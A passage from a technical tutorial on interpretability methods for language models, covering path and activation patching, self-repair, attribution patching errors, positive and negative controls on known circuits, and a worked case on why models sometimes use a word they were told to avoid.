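while all other components keep the inputs they had. The experimenter computes $B$'s new output from $x'$ and inserts it into an otherwise unpatched run. This works because the residual stream is a sum, so one term can change without the rest.

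Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that path patching can distinguish. Component $A$ might affect the output only through $B$, or it might affect the output directly while $B$ strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching the whole of $A$ gives the same result in both cases, but changing just the direct path from $A$ to the output has an effect only in the second.

Researchers can feed the changed input to only an attention head's query, key or value, which separates changes in where the head attends from changes in what it copies.

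Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much this distinction matters in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. They patched whole states at many layers and positions while keeping all later attention weights at their values from the recipient run. This preserved about 90% of the summed effect, so in these tasks most of the effect came from what the heads copied, and only a small share depended on changes in where they attended.

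### When other components compensate

In the naming task, later components partly compensated for a removed head. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation when they removed whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They also found late feed-forward layers that suppress whichever token is most likely. If an attention layer stops promoting that token, these layers suppress it less, which would offset part of the drop in its score.

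Removing a head can change a logit by much less than the head directly contributes to it. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing work on the Hydra effect, report that other components make up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the final logit would change by less than a third of the head's normal contribution.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared the two quantities in the same way for individual heads in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the model's training text. It found partial compensation for many heads in later layers, and the pattern held across model sizes and families. The backup heads that McDougall and colleagues studied compensate by attending more to the correct name, and the suppressing heads by attending less to it.

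Removing the head while keeping later components at their original outputs would measure its direct effect. Removing the head together with its likely backups would test whether the group is necessary. The ordinary ablation is still needed to measure how the rest of the model responds to removing the head alone.

### Patching part of a state

A whole state carries much more than the cue's effect, so researchers also patch single directions within it. This can produce an effect that the original network never had. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a direction made from two unrelated parts:

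$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected part differs between the donor and recipient runs but does not affect the output. The dormant part could affect the output but has the same value in both runs.

In two dimensions, let the recipient's state be $(0, 0)$ and the donor's $(2, 0)$, and let the output depend only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole state leaves the output unchanged, because the second coordinate is 0 in both runs. Along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the donor is $\sqrt{2}$ further than the recipient, so patching only along $v$ adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the recipient's state. This raises the second coordinate to 1, which changes the output and makes $v$ appear to carry the cue's effect.

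Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, in a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing to the naming task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it produces the donor's answer. The same method also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, so a learned direction is not necessarily an illusion.

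In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, patching such a direction moved the answer more than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position. At the verb in the film review, for example, patching the whole state in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the full difference between the prompts, while patching the learned direction moved it by 86%. Much of the excess arose because the patch drew extra attention to the patched position. Keeping later attention weights fixed removed 58% of the excess.

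The training objective causes most of the problem. The usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training favors directions whose effect exceeds that of the whole state. At the final state, the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the true difference, depending on the model. When training started from the same initial directions but aimed to match the true difference, the resulting effects differed from it by a median of 3%.

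A patch along one direction should therefore be compared with a patch of the whole state at the same place. In a cue experiment, this applies to any direction labelled "cat" or "French". If replacing the whole state has no effect, the direction can still be useful for steering the model, but it is poor evidence of how the cue works.

### The gradient shortcut

Patching every head in Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass, which calculates how the output would respond to a very small change in each component. If $M$ is the output measure, $a$ a component's output in the recipient run and $\delta$ the difference between donor and recipient, the estimate is

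$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

This assumes that the response stays proportional for a change as large as $\delta$, which is often false for attention. Suppose a patch raises a head's attention score for the cue from −4 to 0, and the attention weight is the logistic function of the score. The weight rises from 0.018 to 0.5, a change of 0.48. The slope at −4 is 0.0177, so the shortcut gives a change of 4 × 0.0177 ≈ 0.07, about a seventh of the real one.

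*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with real patches on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The error came mainly from how the rest of the network responded, and the patched component's own curvature was a poor guide to it.

They propose adding the next term of the Taylor series:

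$$\hat\Delta_{2} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. In the attention example, the extra term is 0.14, which brings the estimate to 0.21, still less than half of the true change. In the experiments, the correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases, by between 4% and 92%. In Pythia-410M on the naming task, it more than doubled the error, from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

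The ratio of the extra term to the first estimate can also show when that estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In GPT-2 small, the estimate for head 11 in layer 4 was 4.4 times too small, so the head ranked 27th instead of 7th. Its ratio was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

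Attribution patching is therefore useful for choosing which heads to test with activation patching. The shortlist should include heads with a high warning score, because a low estimate alone is not a safe reason to discard a head.

### Interactions that single patches miss

Even exact patches can mislead if an experiment changes only one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse two components, $A$ and a later $B$ that depends on it. Let $a$ and $b$ be numbers that summarise their outputs, both 0 in the original run, and suppose that $b$ becomes equal to $a$ whenever a patch changes $A$ alone. Consider two possible rules for the model's output:

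$$y_1 = a + b, \qquad y_2 = a + b + a(b - a)$$

Patching $A$ to 1 also sets $b$ to 1, and both rules give 2. Patching $B$ to 3 leaves $a$ at 0, and both rules give 3. Patching only one component can't distinguish the rules, because the extra term is always zero. Setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 3 together distinguishes them, because the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 6.

The problem grows with the number of components. A cubic rule for two components has 10 coefficients. If the components depend on one another linearly, single patches can determine only 7 of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, single patches can determine only 16 of 56 coefficients, leaving 71% undetermined.

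Real models do not follow these straight lines exactly, so single patches provide some evidence about interactions. Kadu and colleagues measured how much in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, using pairs of attention layers. For each pair, they calculated the interaction that single patches should find hardest to detect. In 171 of the 185 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching, so its typical size was more than about three times larger. These ratios describe how visible such an interaction would be if it existed, and do not show that the models contain it.

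To measure an actual interaction, Kadu and colleagues compare four runs. If $Y(u, v)$ is the output with $A$ forced to $u$ and $B$ forced to $v$, and 0 stands for a component's original output, the contrast is

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

It is zero if $B$'s effect is the same whether or not $A$ has changed. In the invented example, it is 0 for the first rule and 3 for the second. Single patches generally don't give $Y(u, v)$ or $Y(u, 0)$, because $B$ recomputes its output when $A$ changes.

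Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the naming circuit in GPT-2 small, where certain heads steer later ones towards the right name. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Individual states deviated more, and in the median run the largest deviation was 17.4%. In a second experiment on 24 new prompts, the changes also stayed within the size limits the team had set beforehand. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical error.

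The 2.62% applies only to a test that forced the later head's output to a chosen value. This excluded the main way the earlier head influences the later one, which is by changing where it attends. Near-additivity is plausible under those conditions because both outputs are added to the same residual stream. In an ordinary run, switching off the earlier head could still change what the later head writes. An experiment on a cue that acts through both copying and task state should therefore patch the two sets of heads separately and together, once with fixed outputs and once with outputs recomputed normally.

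### Predictions for the four mechanisms

A standard patch shows where the cue's effect travels, but the choice of donor prompt can also help identify what information travels. Suppose the donor prompt asks for the antonym of "good" and the recipient prompt asks for the comparative of "hot". Patching the answer position after the last layer must produce "bad". If the instruction has created a task state, a patch at an earlier layer may instead produce "cold", because the model applies the donor's task to the recipient's word. A simple association with "bad" should not produce "cold" at any layer. Never seeing "cold" would be weaker evidence, since the task and the word might reach the answer position at the same layer.

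The experimenter may be able to distinguish association from copying by holding the cue's state at its first-layer output through the later layers. Heads could still copy the cue's identity, but the state would lack the facts that later feed-forward layers would have added. Patching changes states without changing the output vectors, so it cannot isolate the effect of similar output vectors. Isolating that effect requires the edit to the output vector described earlier.

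In the table, "reasoning" marks predictions that none of these studies has tested directly.

| Mechanism | Cue-position patch | Answer-position patch | Head ablation | Layer readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The donor's word gains in early layers, as Zhang and McCoy found | The donor's word gains in late layers, as Zhang and McCoy found | The cue's effect shrinks, as Niu and colleagues and Zheng and Shi found | Reasoning: the cue word gains in layers with heads that attend to the cue |
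| Association | Reasoning: the word linked to the donor's cue gains until later positions have read the cue | Reasoning: that word gains once the model has retrieved it | Reasoning: the target falls without the heads that retrieve it; Geva and colleagues blocked attention instead and saw the answer fall | Related words appear in the subject's state, as Geva and colleagues found |
| Task state | The answer that suits the recipient's query gains, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues found at the end of an instruction | Reasoning: the donor's task applies to the recipient's query in some middle layers | Reasoning: many suitable answers fall together | Reasoning: suitable answers gain late and vary with the query |
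| Similar output vectors | Reasoning: the target moves with the token it overlaps with | Reasoning: the same; Velmurugan patched this position but scored only the animals | Reasoning: removing heads that raise the overlapping token also lowers the target | Reasoning: both tokens gain in the same layers |

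## Checking the method on known mechanisms

Some predictions for the four mechanisms are that a patch will have no effect. For example, if a model copies the cue, patching the cue's position after the last copying layer should leave the answer unchanged. But a patch at the wrong token, a noisy measure or a bug would give the same result. A null result therefore means little until the same pipeline has passed a positive control, which is a test of whether it can find a known effect.

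Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a control that failed. The experiment measured how far directions in the states of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lay within a three-dimensional subspace related to moral content. The controls were moral directions, which should have scored higher than random ones. At the last token before the model's reply, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the top 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score at that token was therefore not evidence that a direction lay outside the subspace. The states there vary along only about 14.7 effective dimensions, so a random direction typically scores about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$. If the states varied equally along all 4,096 dimensions, it would score about 0.03.

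A control that works at one layer can also fail at another. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the control removed a direction that strongly affects the logit of a chosen word, which should hurt predictions of that word more than other predictions. The test detected this in every case at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, but in only 7% of cases at layer 8 of Pythia-410M. In the other 93%, the removal hurt predictions of the chosen word less than other predictions. Experimenters should therefore run the positive control at every layer where they want to report a null result.

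Even for a null result with a good control, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends the conclusion "not established", because the cue could still act through a pathway that the experiment didn't test.

### The indirect-object circuit

Circuits that researchers have already traced in trained models can serve as positive controls. The best-known example is the naming circuit in GPT-2 small. If a prompt opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the circuit supplies "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect-object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Across 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

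The team worked backwards from the logits with path patching, using donor prompts with three unrelated names. They found 26 heads among the model's 144. In the list below, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less clearly, 0.10) attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
2. Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) mark "went" as the word after "John". Induction heads (5.5, 6.9 and, less clearly, 5.8 and 5.9) at the second "John" then attend to "went", which gives another signal that the name is a repeat.
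3. At the answer position, S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) read these signals from the second "John". They change the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John". The S stands for subject.
4. Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
5. Negative name-mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Head 10.7 is the copy suppressor that McDougall and colleagues studied.
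6. Eight backup heads (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) take over much of the copying if the name movers are off.

Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. When they applied a name mover's OV circuit to a name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also changed the S-inhibition heads' signals about the repeated name's position and identity. The resulting logit difference was approximately

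$$D \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{identity}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. Position therefore matters more than identity. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16.

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit implies, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more mistakes. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 0.7% of the original prompts, 23.4% of prompts with an extra sentence that repeated the right name, and 0.4% of prompts with an extra sentence that repeated the wrong name instead.

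This is strong evidence for the main heads, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. With all other heads replaced by their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues then removed the same sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should have similar effects if the circuit is complete. For the worst sets they found, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, 87% of the original value. They also left the feed-forward layers largely unexplained, although the model fails at the task when the feed-forward layers after the first are removed.

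A pipeline tested on this circuit should therefore find the three name movers, the two suppressors and the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers' queries. Finding a head outside this list isn't necessarily an error.

The experimenter should first check that the model performs the task on the chosen prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, probably because it required the right name to be the top token, not just to rank above the other name. The circuit is also a weak test of an AI agent doing the analysis, because the agent may already know the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit and its main types of head from memory.

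### Induction on random tokens

The test for induction heads on repeated random tokens is also a control for models with no published circuit. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on this test.

The experimenter can generate as many sequences as needed and knows which earlier token the model should copy in each one. If the donor sequence has a different token at that position, patching in the donor's state there before the induction heads read it should change the prediction to the donor's token.

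We know where the copied token comes from, but we don't know the full set of heads involved. Most of the name movers and backup heads also favoured the correct next token on these sequences. A head's role can also vary between tasks. In the naming circuit, the induction heads mainly signal the position of the first "John". The control therefore shows that the pipeline can find induction, but not what the same heads do in another prompt.

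### Models built to contain a known algorithm

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a model that implements an algorithm of their choice. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs, written in a language called RASP, into transformer weights. The compiler turns operations that act on each position separately into feed-forward layers, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads.

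One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A feed-forward layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these numbers. For the input "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One of the residual stream's 14 dimensions holds the ones and zeros, and another holds the fractions. An experimenter could write an induction circuit in the same way. One head would record the previous token at every position, and another would attend to the position whose recorded token matches the current one and copy the token at that position.

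A compiled model's mechanism is as certain as the compiler's code, but the model differs from a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, it has no normalisation, and each variable has its own dimensions, orthogonal to the others. Spillover between similar output vectors can't happen in a compiled model, so a method that mistakes spillover for copying could still pass a test on one. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar.

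They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a compressed residual stream. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original model's. It had stored each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for every position, so the original program no longer described exactly how the model sorted.

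Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. They based 85 on RASP programs and one on a simplified version of the naming circuit. They first paired each component of the known circuit with part of the new model, then trained the model with a loss that had three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{paired}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unpaired}}$$

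The first term trains the model to answer correctly. The second trains it so that patching a paired component changes its output exactly as the same patch changes the known program's output. The third, with a weight $w$ between 0.4 and 10 for the main models, penalises any change in output when a patch affects only unpaired components. Without this third term, components outside the intended circuit also influenced the answer. The main models were trained until they passed both patching tests on every validation example.

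These models' weights look much more like those of ordinary trained models than Tracr's do. However, the mechanism is certain only for the kind of patch used in training. When Gupta and colleagues instead set components' outputs to zero, components outside the circuit also affected the model's output. The models are also very small, and each performs only one task.

Known circuits let researchers compare search methods directly. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and uses patching to check the effect, found the true connections better than a method that learns a mask over components ($p \approx 0.0004$). The mask method is similar to the search that Niu and colleagues used for entrainment heads. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and the mask method. Attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over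 several steps did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their training gave the benchmark models unusually small gradients, so the benchmark may underestimate how well some gradient methods work on ordinary models.

### When the score prefers a worse circuit

Even a perfect search can return the wrong circuit if its score favours the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) on ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained language models, including the naming task. They kept each candidate circuit's connections and replaced the signals on all other connections with zeros, averages or signals from another prompt.

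They then compared two measures of each circuit $S$. Faithfulness, which search methods commonly try to maximise, depends on how closely the circuit's output distribution $p_S$ matches that of the intact model, $p_M$:

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p_M(v)\log\frac{p_M(v)}{p_S(v)}\right]$$

The second measure, $Q$, is the share of a circuit's answers on 100 new prompts that match the intact model's answers. For one task, comparing years, it is the share of answers that are valid. $Q$ is always measured with replacement signals from other prompts. Geng and colleagues called two circuits of equal size misranked if the one with the lower $Q$ scored better on faithfulness.

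They first created candidates without a search method, by swapping components in and out of the known circuits. With replacement signals from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of candidate pairs in the pretrained models, depending on the task. For the year task, the share rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when zeros were used instead of signals from other prompts. In those misranked pairs, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher had a $Q$ 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

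Next they ran four search methods 30 times on each task, for a total of 1,680 runs. In the pretrained models, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs found by the same method when the signals came from other prompts. The average loss in $Q$ was only 0.9 to 2.0 points, so many of these pairs were nearly equal. Using averages or zeros instead made misranking more common for every method.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the replacement signals, which change the inputs to the components that remain. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, so some corrections could be due to chance. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how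 often it reverses a correct ranking.

The study shows that faithfulness and $Q$ often disagree, but a high $Q$ doesn't establish the mechanism either. In one InterpBench task, the known circuit matched 97.3% of the model's answers, while circuits found by one method averaged 99.8%. The published circuit for completing Python documentation matched only 34%, so it is a poor reference for judging a search. When a model's circuit is known, counting how many of its connections a method finds is a more direct test than either score.

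### A direct cue in the same prompt

A control in GPT-2 small can't show that the code patches the right token in a Llama prompt, so the experimenter can also put a stronger cue, such as the target word itself, in the same place in that prompt. For example, if an experiment tests whether "Japan" before the question about Greece raises the probability of "Asia", replacing "Japan" with "Asia" provides a positive control with the same question, layers and scoring.

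Ma and Rui's rhyme experiment had a similar control. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word changed the rhyme about three-quarters of the time, so a general failure of the patching or scoring doesn't explain the near-zero results at the newline. An error specific to the newline is possible, but the large effect of patching the newline in Gemma-3-27B makes that less likely.

With a direct cue, the experimenter knows where the effect starts, but not which route it takes to the output. The cue probably works by copying, so detecting its effect doesn't show that the pipeline can detect the other mechanisms. Putting "France" before a question whose answer is "Paris" could test whether the pipeline detects association, and an instruction to give antonyms could test whether it detects a task state. To create spillover of a known size, the experimenter could add a multiple of the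 output vector for "eagle" to the normalised final state and calculate how much the logit of "owl" should rise.

### Matching the size of the control

A direct cue usually has a much larger effect than the cue under study. Suppose the direct cue raises the target's logit by 3 on average, with a standard error of 0.2. The effect is 15 standard errors from zero, so the experiment will almost certainly detect it. If the cue under study raises the logit by only 0.1, with the same standard error, the experiment will find a statistically significant effect only about 8% of the time.

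A standard formula, which *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) also uses, gives the effect that an experiment would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level:

$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = (1.960 + 0.842) \times 0.2 \approx 0.56$$

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the experiment can still detect smaller effects but is less likely to. Detecting an effect of 0.1 with 80% probability would require a standard error of about 0.036, which takes 31 times as many independent prompts. An experiment with 25 prompts would instead need about 785.

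With few independent prompts, the normal approximation understates the uncertainty. For five prompt pairs, as in Ma and Rui's patching experiment, the significance cut-off is 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. Sampling more answers per pair would not change this cut-off.

The control should therefore be weak enough to match the effect in question. One way is to move the recipient's state only part of the way towards the donor's:

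$$x' = x_{\text{recipient}} + \lambda\,(x_{\text{donor}} - x_{\text{recipient}})$$

The experimenter can use separate prompts to find a $\lambda$ that raises the target's logit by 0.1 on average. Choosing $\lambda = 0.1/3$ may not work, because attention and normalisation don't respond in proportion to the change. The experimenter then runs the full pipeline on many samples of the planned size and counts how often it finds the weakened effect.

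If the method detects a known effect 80% of the time, a null result is reasonable evidence against an effect of that size at the tested location, but if it does so only 8% of the time, a null result provides almost no evidence. *SeqMaestro* (2026) uses the same principle in genomics, where a null result is informative only if the analysis can recover a planted effect of comparable size.

### Negative controls

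Negative controls test whether the method finds effects that aren't there. Each control in the table detects a different problem.

| Control | Expected result | Likely problem if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a state into its own run | No change | The code changes something besides the chosen state |
| Shuffle the donors' scores | No link between outputs and the newly assigned donors | The statistical method creates a link |
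| Score the wrong targets | Little change | The patch affects many words at once |
| Use an unrelated donor prompt | No consistent rise in the target | Any foreign state has the same effect |
| Switch off random heads | Much less change than with the chosen heads | Removing that many heads damages the model |

Velmurugan ran the first three in the experiment on numbers and animals. Patching a state into its own run gave an error of exactly zero, and shuffled donors had almost no effect. To test wrong targets, Velmurugan paired each animal's results with the scores of each of the other 17 animals. For these wrong pairings, donor control averaged over depth was at most 0.011 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.015 in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.254 and 0.540 for the right animals.

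Random heads are a fair comparison only if they match the chosen heads in number and layer and produce outputs of similar size. A random set of mostly inactive heads would make almost any chosen set look important.

A method that never finds anything will pass the first four tests in the table, which is why they can't replace a positive control.

### Corrected errors in two studies

Velmurugan's first analysis failed the shuffled-donor test because its outcome and predictor shared the recipient's score. The simplest version of such an analysis shows how large the false effect can be. Let $d$ and $r$ be the donor's and recipient's original scores, and let the patched score be

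$$p = \alpha + \beta d + \gamma r + \varepsilon$$

Replace each donor's score with that of a random other donor, $d'$, and regress $p - r$ on $d' - r$. If the scores are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p-r,\;d'-r)}{\operatorname{Var}(d'-r)} = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}$$

The slope should be zero because $d'$ is unrelated to the patch. But at a late layer, where the patch has replaced most of the recipient's information, $\gamma$ is close to 0 and the slope is close to 0.5. The values of $\gamma$ that Velmurugan later measured in the 8-billion-parameter model would give false slopes of 0.03 halfway through the layers, 0.28 three-quarters of the way through and 0.48 near the end. Even with randomly assigned donors, this could look like the donor's influence gradually increasing.

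The corrected regression includes $d$ and $r$ as separate predictors, so it no longer attributes recipient-related changes to a shuffled donor. Velmurugan found the error in a small trial and changed the method before collecting the main data.

Rana corrected several errors in the first version of the study of forbidden words, including two in the code that reads and patches internal states. Because of one of these, the code applied the final normalisation twice when reading the last layer with the logit lens. This can change which token ranks first, because normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Suppose the last state is (3, 1), the weights are (1, 2), and the output vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "London". Normalising once gives a state proportional to (3, 2), so "Paris" ranks first. Normalising again gives a state proportional to (3, 4), so "London"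 ranks first.

The other error affected activation patching. The code reused a cached state that earlier patches had changed, so a measurement at one layer could include the effects of patches at other layers. Rana fixed this by starting a fresh run for every patch, then repeated all the experiments with the corrected code.

The new version includes checks for both errors. The logit lens must reproduce the model's output at the last layer, and a run with no patch must give exactly the original probability. The second check has to run both before and after other patches to catch a modified cache. Repeating the patches in a different order would also reveal the problem, because the order shouldn't affect the results.

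## Worked case: naming a forbidden word

The instruction "Do not use the word 'Paris'" puts "Paris" into the prompt, where attention heads can copy it. Naming the word could therefore raise its probability, even as the prohibition lowers it. Rana measured the combined effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used layer readouts and activation patching to look for its source. All results below come from the corrected version of the study.

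### Does the instruction raise the probability?

Rana used 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as "The largest planet in our solar system is ____". The baseline version of each prompt asked for one word, and a second version added an instruction not to use the expected answer, here "Jupiter". Rana calls the expected answer's baseline probability, $P_0$, semantic pressure. $P_1$ is its probability with the instruction. The model answered the second version of each prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 answers.

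| Baseline probability | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 4.4% to 6.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 9.8% to 18.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 16.5% to 26.6% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 18.3% to 25.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 41.3% to 46.7% |

In every row except the first, the model used the word less often than the row's lowest baseline probability. The instruction therefore works on average, but poorly for the most expected answers.

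Violations would rise with pressure even if naming the word had no effect. Suppose the instruction always lowers the word's log-odds by 2.5. A word with a probability of 0.9 would then drop to 0.42, and one with a probability of 0.1 would drop to 0.009. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend with questions that never name the answer, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When eight models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. In the six open models, this happened more often when the original answer had a higher probability. "Madrid" is not in the prompt, so copying can't explain these failures.

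Rana divided the prompts by whether the model used the forbidden word when it always picked the most likely next token. It used the word in 624 prompts (failures) and avoided it in 1,876 (successes). The instruction backfired, raising the word's probability, in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. Together that is about 410 prompts, or one in six.

Even the difference between 27.2% and 12.8% comes partly from how the prompts were selected. A failure requires a high $P_1$, so selecting failures also selects prompts in which $P_1$ happened to exceed $P_0$. The count also includes rises of any size, and some of the smallest could be numerical error.

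In most failures, the model gave the forbidden word even though the instruction had not raised its probability. The instruction lowered the probability by more than 10 percentage points in 39.9% of all failures. In another 32.9%, the probability fell by 10 points or less, or stayed the same.

### Attention to the word

Attending more to "Paris" than to "Do not" cannot explain why the model disobeys, because the model does this slightly more often when it obeys. Rana compared the attention that the answer position gave to each, averaged over layers. The forbidden word received more in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The first version of the study attributed most failures to this pattern without checking the successes.

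Attention to "Paris" is also ambiguous, because the state at that position may already contain the prohibition. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that by layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from the state at a negated word, in phrases such as "not an amphibian", whether "not" came before it. In Gemma-3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negation reached the answer position mainly through other words in the question, with little effect along the direct path from "not". A head that attends to "Paris" could therefore be reading "not Paris", and low attention to "Do not" doesn't mean the model has missed it.

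Averaging attention across heads can also hide the heads that matter. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of instruction in Llama-2-7b-chat. The ten heads that contributed most to suppressing the right answer gave the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention on average, while the remaining heads gave it 0.86%. The average over all 1,024 heads is about 1.04%. Halving the top ten heads' attention to the word would lower that average only to 0.95%.

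In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) measured attention to a word in Llama-3.1-8B. Average attention was slightly lower when the prompt forbade the word than when the prompt merely mentioned it, but one head in layer 14 gave the word 6.8 percentage points more attention when it was forbidden.

### Where failures and successes separate

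With the logit lens, the forbidden word gains probability only in the last layers. Failures separate from successes at layers 22 to 27 (the model has 28 layers, numbered from 0). The two groups must differ by the end because the final output defines them, so the lens is useful for estimating the layer where the difference first appears. Plotting probabilities tends to make that estimate too late.

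Rana then used direct logit attribution on the 903 prompts with a baseline probability of at least 0.8. With the instruction, the feed-forward part of layer 27 added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention in the same layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. If nothing else changed, the feed-forward difference of 2.8 would multiply the word's odds by about 16.

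The attribution covers only the forbidden word's logit, so it does not show that the last feed-forward layer overrides the instruction. If the layer also added 2.8 more to the alternatives' logits in failures, it would not favour the forbidden word. Measuring the layer's effect on the difference between the forbidden word's logit and that of the model's best permitted answer would settle this.

The layer might also just strengthen whichever answer is already ahead. Without the instruction, its contributions were nearly the same in both groups, as expected if the word led in both. With the instruction, the word led only in failures, and the layer's larger contribution there could result from weak suppression earlier. In the language-switching model, too, the last feed-forward layer acted on a signal that attention had delivered much earlier.

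At layers 25 to 27, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit more with the instruction than without it. Copy-suppressing heads would have this effect, but the attribution doesn't identify the heads responsible.

### Reading the patches

For the patching experiment, Rana took 25 failures and 25 successes from each of the five pressure ranges. In each case, Rana copied the state at the answer position from the baseline run into the run with the instruction. The table shows how this changed the word's probability.

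| State replaced after layer | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 18 to 19 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 24 to 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| 26 to 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The largest number, +0.38, is the least informative because it comes from layer 27, where the patch must reproduce the baseline output. It only measures how far the instruction had lowered the word's probability in these 125 successes.

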